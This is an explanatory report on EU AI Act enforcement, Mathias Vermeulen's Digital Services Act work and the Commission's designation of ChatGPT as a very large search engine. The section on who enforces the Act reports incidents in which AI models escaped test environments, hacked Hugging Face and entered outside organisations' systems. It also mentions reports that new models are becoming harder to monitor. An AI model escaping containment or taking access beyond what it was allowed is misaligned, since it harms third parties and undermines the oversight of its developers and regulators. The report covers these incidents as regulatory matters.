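# Mathias Vermeulen and the enforcement of the EU AI Act

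## Vermeulen's work and the three laws it concerns

Mathias Vermeulen is a specialist in European Union technology law and a co-founder and director of AWO, a law firm and consultancy that works on data protection, online platforms and artificial intelligence. He writes mostly about the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online intermediaries, platforms and search engines. His main focus is how outside researchers can get access to data that the largest platforms do not make public.

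The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted it in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models until 2 August 2026. Vermeulen has published almost nothing specifically about the AI Act. His work is still relevant to it because some companies, including OpenAI, are now subject to both the DSA and the AI Act, and because regulators and researchers have already had difficulties under the DSA that may well recur under the AI Act.

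### From human rights law to platform data

Vermeulen started out in human rights. After early posts at the UN human rights office, the International Commission of Jurists and the European University Institute, he spent three years as lead investigator for the UN Special Rapporteur who monitors human rights in counter-terrorism. The fullest account of his career is *Mathias Vermeulen*, a profile from the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) conference in Brussels.

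From 2014 to 2019 he advised Marietje Schaake, a Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament, on digital policy. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Mathias Vermeulen*, his work there included copyright reform, the regulation of online content, the EU Cybersecurity Act, the digital chapters of trade agreements and export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. He left Parliament before the Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021, so he knows both laws as an outside adviser and commentator.

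While working for Schaake, he completed a doctorate in European privacy law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2017), where he is still a fellow of the Centre for Law, Science, Technology and Society. He also advised the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. There he developed projects on researchers' access to data and on open-source auditing of consumer platforms. He has continued to work on data access since.

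### AWO and its clients

AWO grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The philanthropic organisation Luminate paid for a consultant to work out the business model and then gave the firm a start-up grant. Under the plan in Luminate's *Introducing a new data rights agency*, AWO would bring individual claims, challenge government policies in court and sue over mass misuse of data. A consultancy arm would do public policy work and sell compliance advice, with affordable rates for non-profits and democratic institutions.

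AWO's clients now include NGOs, companies and governments, according to EDPS's *Mathias Vermeulen*, a speaker profile published by the EU's data protection supervisor. In text it supplied for Chambers' *Office Profile*, an entry in a directory of law firms, AWO says it has brought cases against Google and Meta, advised the UK's data protection regulator on machine learning, and worked for an unnamed "major internet browser provider". Lucie Audibert, a colleague of Vermeulen's, acts for EU policymakers on AI, according to Legal 500's *AWO*, another directory entry.

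AWO earns money from work on the laws Vermeulen comments on, and it has gone to court against two of the companies those laws regulate most strictly. Readers can probably expect him to favour a broad reading of the rules and generous access for outsiders. His legal arguments are therefore worth checking against the text of the law, and he usually cites the provision he relies on. His two articles on chatbots identify him as working for AWO but mention no client with an interest in the outcome.

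### What he has published, and on which law

The earliest of Vermeulen's main texts is the 2021 essay *The Keys to the Kingdom*. According to his author page, *Mathias Vermeulen*, at the Knight First Amendment Institute, Columbia University's free-speech institute, the essay deals with how to overcome worries about data protection law so that independent researchers can use platform data.

In 2023 Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine, a senior associate at AWO, wrote a long paper on whether the DSA covers generative AI (systems that produce text or images in response to a prompt). In the winter of 2023–24 they condensed a longer article on the same question into a post for a London School of Economics blog. They returned to the question on 4 September 2026, days after the Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest duties. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen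 and Lemoine, 2026) considers what OpenAI will now have to do.

The AI Act hardly figures in any of this work. The blog post mentions it only as background. Legislators were still negotiating over large language models, and their political agreement of 8 December 2023 brought such systems under the heading of "general-purpose AI models". Vermeulen and Lemoine give no opinion in the post on who should enforce the rules or how. The text of the 2026 article does not name the AI Act. It uses the phrase "general-purpose AI model" once, in an argument about risk assessments under the DSA. Its discussion of what might follow the designation turns to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition-style law for dominant "gatekeeper" platforms.

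No article by Vermeulen on AI Act enforcement has been found in English or Dutch, though he may have discussed the subject on conference panels, in podcasts or in French-language interviews. AWO as a firm does follow the AI Act. Lemoine's author biography lists it among her subjects, and AWO publishes a monthly newsletter, the *Algorithm Governance Roundup*. The September 2025 issue included an interview about the code of practice for AI models with the person who led the code's development for the Commission's AI Office. None of this shows what Vermeulen himself thinks about AI Act enforcement. Readers can only infer his view from his work on the DSA, and he has not endorsed that inference.

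### What the three laws regulate

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. It binds the "controller", who decides why and how to use the data, and the "processor", who handles data on the controller's behalf. Every controller, whether a village dentist or Google, needs a legal ground for each use, such as consent or a contract, and has to let people see, correct and in many cases delete the data it holds about them. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. National data protection authorities do most of the enforcement. A developer who trains a model on text about identifiable people is processing personal data, so the GDPR applied to chatbots before the AI Act existed.

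The DSA deals with companies that carry or store what other people publish. Vermeulen and Lemoine's blog post sets out the basic types: "mere conduit", "caching" and "hosting" (storing information at a user's request). Search engines fit none of these neatly, but the DSA covers them too. Larger services have more duties. Every intermediary needs a point of contact for authorities and users. The Commission can designate a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as a "very large" platform or search engine. Its operator must then assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission supervises these heavier duties. A Digital Services Coordinator in each member state oversees the rest and decides on researchers' requests for non-public data.

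The AI Act borrows its structure from product safety law. It binds "providers", who develop an AI system or put one on the EU market under their own name, and "deployers", who use one in their work. It sorts systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's explanatory page *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and indiscriminately scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties. These uses include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on loans, and AI in products such as surgical robots. Some lower-risk systems carry transparency duties, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine. Most AI systems fall into the lowest class, for which the Act adds few or no duties.

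### Models, systems and two kinds of systemic risk

During the negotiations, legislators added a separate set of rules that apply to general-purpose AI models regardless of their use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes these models as able to perform a wide range of tasks and as becoming the basis for many AI systems. For example, OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose AI models, and ChatGPT is an AI system built on them.

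Who enforces the Act depends on whether a rule applies to a general-purpose model or to a system. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the rules on systems. The term comes from product law and refers to national bodies that check goods already on sale and can order a seller to fix or withdraw them. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, calls the result a hybrid model of enforcement. A complaint about a chatbot could therefore fall to the AI Office or to a national authority, depending on whether the fault is in the model or in the product around it, and an outsider often won't be able to tell which.

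The AI Act also classifies some general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk", based on their "high-impact capabilities". These are abilities so advanced that a failure or misuse could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights, and could spread through all the products built on the model. Nobody can measure that directly, so the law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion). The provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. Industry experts expected the threshold to cover many models already on the market, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*.

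The DSA also uses the phrase "systemic risk", but with a different meaning. Under the DSA, a service must assess systemic risks because of the size of its audience, and those risks are social ones, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, media pluralism and the well-being of minors. Under the AI Act, a model qualifies because of its capabilities, for which training compute serves as a proxy. A powerful model with few European users could therefore be a systemic risk under the AI Act but fall outside the DSA's strictest tier, while the reverse would be true of a mediocre recommendation algorithm on a huge social network. The two laws overlap in the case of ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large search engine under the DSA. Because the meanings differ, Vermeulen's arguments about systemic risk under the DSA do not automatically apply to the AI Act.

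### What model providers have to do

The duties come in two tiers, as Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, lay out for the think tank interface. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation on how it built and tested the model, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
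- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights-holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Only the last duty on the list requires a provider to publish information about how the model was made. The documentation goes to the AI Office and the technical information goes to business customers, so researchers and journalists have no right to either.

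Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate the risks they find, record and report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack. Loyens & Loeff's *The second wave of AI Act provisions enters into force*, a law firm's summary, briefly lists the same duties. These duties closely resemble the DSA's cycle of assessing and mitigating risk, but the AI Act does not generally require independent audits of these models and has no counterpart to the DSA's procedure for vetting researchers. Providers can show they meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the AI Office published in July 2025.

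### The calendar

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. In 2026 the EU changed several of those dates through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules for AI systems |
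| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law |

For a year, model providers had legal duties that nobody could enforce. During that time the AI Office collected information from providers and held what the law firm WSGR calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported these powers days before they took effect. Providers of older models still have until August 2027 to comply, so a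 company can be selling two models that are under different obligations.

The rules for high-risk systems have been delayed the most. The Omnibus postponed most of them by sixteen months from the original date of August 2026, and the rest by twelve months from August 2027. It also narrowed the rules. Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *brAInfood*, a guide from a Flemish centre on data and society, notes that makers of AI-driven machinery will only have to follow their own sector's safety rules. The authorities may also limit some AI Act requirements for other products where existing safety law gives equal or better protection.

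A job applicant rejected by a CV-sorting program cannot invoke the AI Act's high-risk rules against the employer or the software's maker until December 2027. Until then, the applicant has to rely on older law, mainly equal-treatment rules and the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions.

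## Who can enforce the AI Act, and what earlier laws teach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during testing. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act against model providers took effect on 2 August, so the two incidents became the first real test of those powers.

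### From a question to a fine

Suppose the Commission suspects that OpenAI failed to assess the risk of its agents escaping during a test. The AI Office would normally start by demanding documentation and other information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so after a warning about systemic risk from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

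The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details of an evaluation. The Commission can ask to query the model through an API (a channel for other software), read its source code, obtain its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and inspect the computers it runs on. Its investigators can have at least as much access as the provider's own staff. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the investigators do, because the provider could otherwise work out the tests and prepare its model for them.

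The Commission may bring in outside experts, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous twelve months. Christoph thinks few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, and this check will probably leave even fewer available.

If the evaluation confirms the problem, the Commission can use Article 93 to require OpenAI to comply with its duties or reduce the risk. In the most serious cases, it can require OpenAI to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. OpenAI could instead offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

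Before fining a provider under Article 101, the Commission must also send it preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply in writing and, on request, let it see the case file. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The same limit applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model.

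The Commission must open formal proceedings to impose a fine, but it can request information, evaluate a model and order measures without them. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial review of the evidence suggests an infringement.

The Commission has no deadline for reaching a decision, but it must impose any fine within five years of the end of the conduct, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Each new request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

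### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, but did not name them. Its spokesman told AFP that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

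Ten days later the same spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said publicly that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German report on the briefing, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate requests about the summer's break-ins. It had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

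In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission has not announced a fine, an evaluation or a corrective measure against any model provider.

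Even if proceedings open, the companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. That argument is probably stronger for a model already on sale. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship.

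Timing could also be a problem, because both incidents happened before the Commission could fine anyone. Its case would be stronger if it could show that a failure continued after 2 August.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 amendment

Breaches involving high-risk systems normally fall to a different enforcer, the national market surveillance authority. Once the rules for these systems apply in December 2027, a start-up selling a faulty CV-sorting program will answer to one of these authorities. They can obtain documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They can also propose joint investigations with the Commission.

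The Digital Omnibus moved some systems from these authorities to the AI Office. The recitals (explanatory notes) in the final text from the Council of the European Union describe two groups:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system;
- systems that are themselves very large platforms or search engines under the DSA, or that are embedded in one.

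The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority for these systems, according to a summary by the European Parliament. It therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the models underneath it, so someone complaining about ChatGPT no longer needs to work out whether the chatbot or the model is at fault. People complaining about the many chatbots that other companies build on OpenAI's models still need to work this out.

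The amendment also leaves supervision split in some cases. If Google sold a CV-sorting tool built on its own Gemini model, the AI Office would supervise Google, but a national authority would supervise an outside employer that used the tool. National authorities also continue to supervise AI in products already covered by EU safety law, and systems used by courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists these exceptions.

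Member states had to designate their national authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. In March 2026 the Commission's public list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states, by Marcelin's count. The list marks three of the eight, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as still awaiting final adoption. France and Germany were among the states missing. The list may understate progress, since a state can choose an authority before the Commission publishes its name, and more states have probably acted since. But in August the Commission was still reminding governments to designate and fund their authorities properly (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

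### What signing the code of practice changes

The code of practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares reported that by July 2026 its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's AI company had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed at all.

Signing the code gives a provider an accepted way to show compliance. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust, and Christoph notes that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But signatories can still be investigated. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies now closest to formal proceedings, have both signed.

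Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories. It can choose how to meet them, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own method is adequate.

The code turns broad duties into specific things the regulator can check. For example, signatories have to name who inside the company oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works. They must describe these roles in their safety framework and give those people enough money, staff and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of this commitment, includes a detailed checklist that an investigator could compare line by line with a signatory's framework. With Meta, the investigator would have to start from the Act's more general wording.

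### How many people do the work

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Stan, writing two days earlier, put the unit that evaluates models at 36. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave a figure of more than 40 for the AI safety unit in an earlier parliamentary answer. The figures of 38, 36 and more than 40 probably describe roughly the same unit, counted at different times or in different ways.

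By any of these counts, the two main teams have between 70 and 80 people. They have to read the replies from more than 30 companies, evaluate some of the most complex software in the world and supervise the systems that the Omnibus added. The scientific panel's 60 members can help, but they are advisers, not AI Office staff.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Omnibus includes a recital that the AI Office should have adequate staff and money, but a recital creates no enforceable duty, and this one does not change the EU's budget procedure.

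### Is central enforcement faster?

The AI Act combines the enforcement designs of two earlier laws. Under the GDPR, national authorities enforce the law, and one of them takes the lead for each company that operates across borders. Under the DSA, supervision of the largest services is centralized.

| | GDPR | DSA, largest services | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Lead authority in the country of the company's main EU office | The Commission | The Commission for general-purpose models and some systems; national authorities for most other systems |
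| Highest fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | 4% | 6% | 3% for model providers |
| Is the enforcer independent of government? | Yes, by law | No, the Commission is the EU's executive | Only at national level |

Christoph argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that slowed the GDPR. Many large technology companies have their main EU office in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads most of the big GDPR cases. It must send its draft decisions to other national authorities, and a European board settles any dispute between them. The privacy group noyb complained about advertising on Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR began to apply, in May 2018. The Irish regulator announced fines totalling €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

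The Commission started faster under the DSA. The DSA's rules for the largest services took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X that December. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed within months. None of the four cases led to a fine in the first year.

The Commission imposed the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after opening the case. The fine covered X's paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. The Commission had not yet decided the harder part of the case, on illegal content and the manipulation of information. Cases can end much sooner when a company concedes. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a rewards programme from the EU less than four months after the Commission opened proceedings.

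The X case took less than half as long as the Facebook and Instagram one, though two cases are weak evidence and X's fine, under the DSA, was less than a third of the size. Centralising enforcement removes the argument over which country leads and the wait for other authorities to agree. Hearing the company's reply and proving a breach still take as long, and every large case joins the same queue. At the pace of the X case, proceedings opened against OpenAI in January 2027 would end in a fine around the start of 2029, by which time OpenAI will almost certainly have replaced the models involved.

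The AI Act compares less favourably on high-risk systems. National authorities still do most of the enforcement for these systems, and Marcelin reports that researchers are concerned it could be uneven across the EU. The Act also lacks the GDPR's one-stop shop, so a company selling the same recruitment software in several countries could face several authorities with different views of it.

### Political pressure

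Centralising also makes enforcement easier to pressure politically, because a foreign government that wants to stop an AI Act case against a model provider needs to persuade only one institution. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States on behalf of the whole EU, and most of the leading model providers are American. Soares reported that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

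The Commission fined both Google and X despite American objections, so pressure does not always work. It is harder to know whether pressure has delayed cases or reduced fines, because the Commission doesn't publish the cases it decides not to open. National enforcement can also be swayed, since a country that depends on a few large employers has reasons to be lenient with them. But GDPR authorities are at least legally independent of their governments, while the AI Office is part of the Commission.

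Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's president and Virkkunen, urging them to use the powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission has asked many questions but has not yet shown how it will respond to an unsatisfactory answer.

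### Company reports and court documents

Vermeulen has also raised a problem about evidence. In an October 2025 post, he remarked that DSA investigators may learn more from documents in US litigation than from the platforms' own risk assessments. Under the DSA, a platform writes its own assessment, knowing that the regulator will read it. In a US lawsuit, the other side can obtain emails, internal studies and presentations that employees wrote for each other. These can show what the company knew and when, including warnings that do not appear in its risk assessment.

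He was writing about platforms, but the point seems to apply to model providers too, since they also assess their own risks and report the results to the regulator that may fine them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others similarly complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They argue that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office's dissatisfaction with the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered also supports their argument.

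Litigation documents matter less to the AI Office than to regulators of social networks, because its investigators can run many tests on an AI model themselves. If a provider reports that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, they can check by asking the model for that help. Much of the harm a social network does depends on how millions of people use it, which is hard to reproduce from outside.

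Testing the model is less useful for working out what happened inside the company. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission would need to know whether staff had warned that the test environment was insecure, and what managers did about it. It can demand records of this under Article 91, but it has to know what to ask for. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit over the hack, which could reveal some of those records. But US courts often seal such records, and companies settle many cases before trial, so the AI Office cannot count on seeing them.

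## Whether a chatbot falls under the DSA as well as the AI Act

The AI Act applies to every chatbot on the EU market, though it imposes only light duties on most of them. The DSA applies to only some chatbots, because its drafters had in mind companies that pass on other people's content, and a chatbot writes its own. Vermeulen and Lemoine examined this problem in their LSE blog post of winter 2023–24. In August 2026 the Commission settled the question for ChatGPT by designating it as a very large search engine, but it is still open for most other chatbots.

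### Vermeulen and Lemoine's tests

The longer paper behind the post is on SSRN, an online library of research papers. Vermeulen and Lemoine start with hosting, which means storing information that users provide. A chatbot keeps the user's prompt on its servers, so one could argue that it hosts prompts. One could even stretch the argument to the chatbot's answers, since they result from the user's prompt. Vermeulen and Lemoine do not commit to either reading.

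Their next test is whether the service is an online platform, meaning a host that also spreads users' information to the public. Most chatbots fail this test because they show each answer only to the person who asked. They would therefore not be very large platforms even under a generous reading of "hosting".

The third test looked more promising. Under the DSA, a search engine has to cover "in principle, all websites" and can return its results "in any format". A model that answers only from its training data arguably doesn't search any websites. But ChatGPT and Google's Bard (now Gemini) could also draw on current web pages, so Vermeulen and Lemoine thought they could qualify. The Commission might designate them as very large search engines once they had enough users.

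Finally, a chatbot may be part of a service that the DSA already covers. Microsoft built Bing Chat into Bing, a very large search engine. If the chatbot is an integral part of Bing, all of Bing's duties apply to it, including the advertising rules and data access for researchers. If it is a "related system", Microsoft only has to include it in Bing's risk assessment and reduce the risks it finds.

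Snapchat is a very large platform too, but its chatbot, My AI, was available only in the app's private messaging. The DSA's platform rules do not cover private messaging, so Vermeulen and Lemoine concluded that the rules do not cover My AI. A 2024 article in Tech Policy Press took the same view of one-to-one chatbots.

The result for My AI is the least convincing of the three. Private messaging is exempt because people are talking to each other, and Vermeulen and Lemoine conceded that a chatbot can hardly count as an "interpersonal communication service" itself. But they thought adding a chatbot probably does not change the legal nature of the messaging service. Some DSA rules would still apply indirectly, such as the limits on using minors' data for targeted advertising.

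In March 2024 the Commission asked the search engines Bing and Google Search and six very large platforms, including Snapchat, how they were dealing with the risks of generative AI in their services, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*.

ChatGPT's "custom GPTs" fit the platform test better. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users can create with their own instructions and files, and publish for any registered user to find. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that they meet the definition of a platform because users supply the content and OpenAI makes it available to the public. OpenAI's custom GPTs have no public usage figures for Europe, so outsiders cannot tell whether they reach 45 million people there.

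### The Commission designates ChatGPT

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA on 31 August 2026, along with Reddit and Roblox, which it classed as very large platforms. Each service had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. All three have until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties that come with designation.

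ChatGPT was far above the threshold. Its search feature alone had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, and the latest figure when it was designated was 159.1 million. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web.

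Vermeulen and Lemoine had identified this route, and for much the same reason. They wrote only that such products "could" qualify and did not predict that the Commission would act. Other scholars, including Beatriz Botero Arcila in 2023, had also argued that the definition of a search engine could cover some chatbots.

In October 2025, the Commission was still "assessing" OpenAI's user figures, and said that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into a service the Commission had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*.

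By then the AI Act had strengthened the case. Recital 119 of the final text says that AI systems may be used to provide search engines, and gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single answer. Courts use recitals to interpret the law. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote their post before the Act was adopted and did not cite this recital.

### How much of ChatGPT the designation covers

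Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, interprets the designation as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversations. On that reading, if a teenager told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and it replied without searching the web, OpenAI would have no duty under the DSA to assess the risks of that conversation.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the DSA may also cover the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, as they had argued about Bing Chat. OpenAI would then have to assess the risks of ordinary conversations as well. They present this reading as arguable and leave open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

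Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that a model answering from memory does the same job as a search engine. They would count all ChatGPT users towards the threshold. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of prompts, and note that the software triggers these searches automatically.

Their argument about answers from memory is hard to reconcile with the definition, which requires a search of websites. The "related system" argument seems stronger. Users get answers from memory and from search in the same window, often without choosing between them, so it would be odd to assess the risks of one and ignore the other.

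### Can a service that writes its own answers be an intermediary?

The main objection to applying the DSA is that OpenAI does not act as an intermediary when ChatGPT writes an answer. The DSA took its basic categories from the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under both laws, a host is generally not liable for illegal content from its users unless it knows about the content and fails to act. The justification is that the host neither writes nor edits what users post.

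Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo explain in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) that chatbots fit this scheme badly because the user supplies only the prompt and the system produces the answer. Philipp Hacker and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, citing a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice in a dispute between L'Oréal and eBay. Under that ruling, a host can lose its protection if it plays an active role, for example by promoting its users' content, and writing the content is an even more active role.

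Joan Barata, a legal scholar, raised a narrower objection in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*. He wanted to separate tools that only help people search from tools that give elaborate answers, even when the answers draw on a search. His distinction could exclude much of what ChatGPT does with the web.

The DSA's wording offers a good reply, at least for chatbots that search the web. A search engine's results can come "in any format", so a written answer can count as well as a list of links. Lawmakers also included search engines even though they never fitted the DSA's three basic types of intermediary. In Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi added that the Commission took a "functional approach" to another DSA term, "provider", when it fined X in December 2025. They also noted that no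 court had yet applied the definition of a search engine to generative AI, so judges could still reject this reading.

Bassini and Palumbo accept that chatbots fit the DSA poorly but would apply it anyway. Chatbot companies would take on the DSA's duties to manage risk and in return get a host's protection from liability. Bassini and Palumbo argue that this would spare companies strict liability for the output of an opaque system, and that it would particularly help small firms.

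The protection is harder to justify for a chatbot than for a social network. If ChatGPT falsely states that a mayor took bribes, the accusation was written by a system OpenAI built, not by a user. Leerssen (2024), in *Embedded GenAI on Social Media*, argues that users do not "provide" AI output in the legal sense, so the protection does not cover it.

The Commission could impose the duties by calling ChatGPT a search engine, without clearly protecting OpenAI from liability. Stan points out that calling it a platform would have given OpenAI that protection. OpenAI might still claim it, since Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are a type of host. But hosts are protected only for information that users provide, so this probably wouldn't help OpenAI with the false story about the mayor.

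### Grok inside and outside X

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. The Commission opened formal DSA proceedings against X in early 2026, after illegal content generated by Grok spread on the network. According to MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*, the central question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok in the EU.

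Bassini and Palumbo point out that the Commission may be able to act against X for integrating Grok but not against Grok itself. Grok also has its own app and website. If someone makes an illegal image in the app and sends it to classmates through a private messaging service, X is not involved and its duties under the DSA do not apply.

The separate app might count as a search engine, since it can search the web. Even then, the strictest duties would apply only if it had 45 million monthly users in the EU and was designated. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to be designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

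A company can change which DSA rules apply to its chatbot by building it into a social network or offering it separately. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

The AI Act closes part of this gap. Its ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026 and covers both Grok's own app and Grok on X. The ban does not cover other problems, such as misleading answers about an election. For those, the Commission would have to show that xAI had failed in its duties for the underlying model.

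### What double coverage means for enforcement

From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess risk under both laws, covering its most capable models under the AI Act and ChatGPT as a service under the DSA.

Bassini and Palumbo use the example of self-harm to show why one assessment cannot replace the other. A developer can test how a model responds to prompts about suicide and train it to respond more safely. The company running the chatbot can also display a warning, end the conversation or contact the emergency services. A model could do well in the tests even if the product built on it had none of these safeguards. The AI Act has few rules for an ordinary chatbot as a product, so the DSA adds most where the harm depends on the design of the service.

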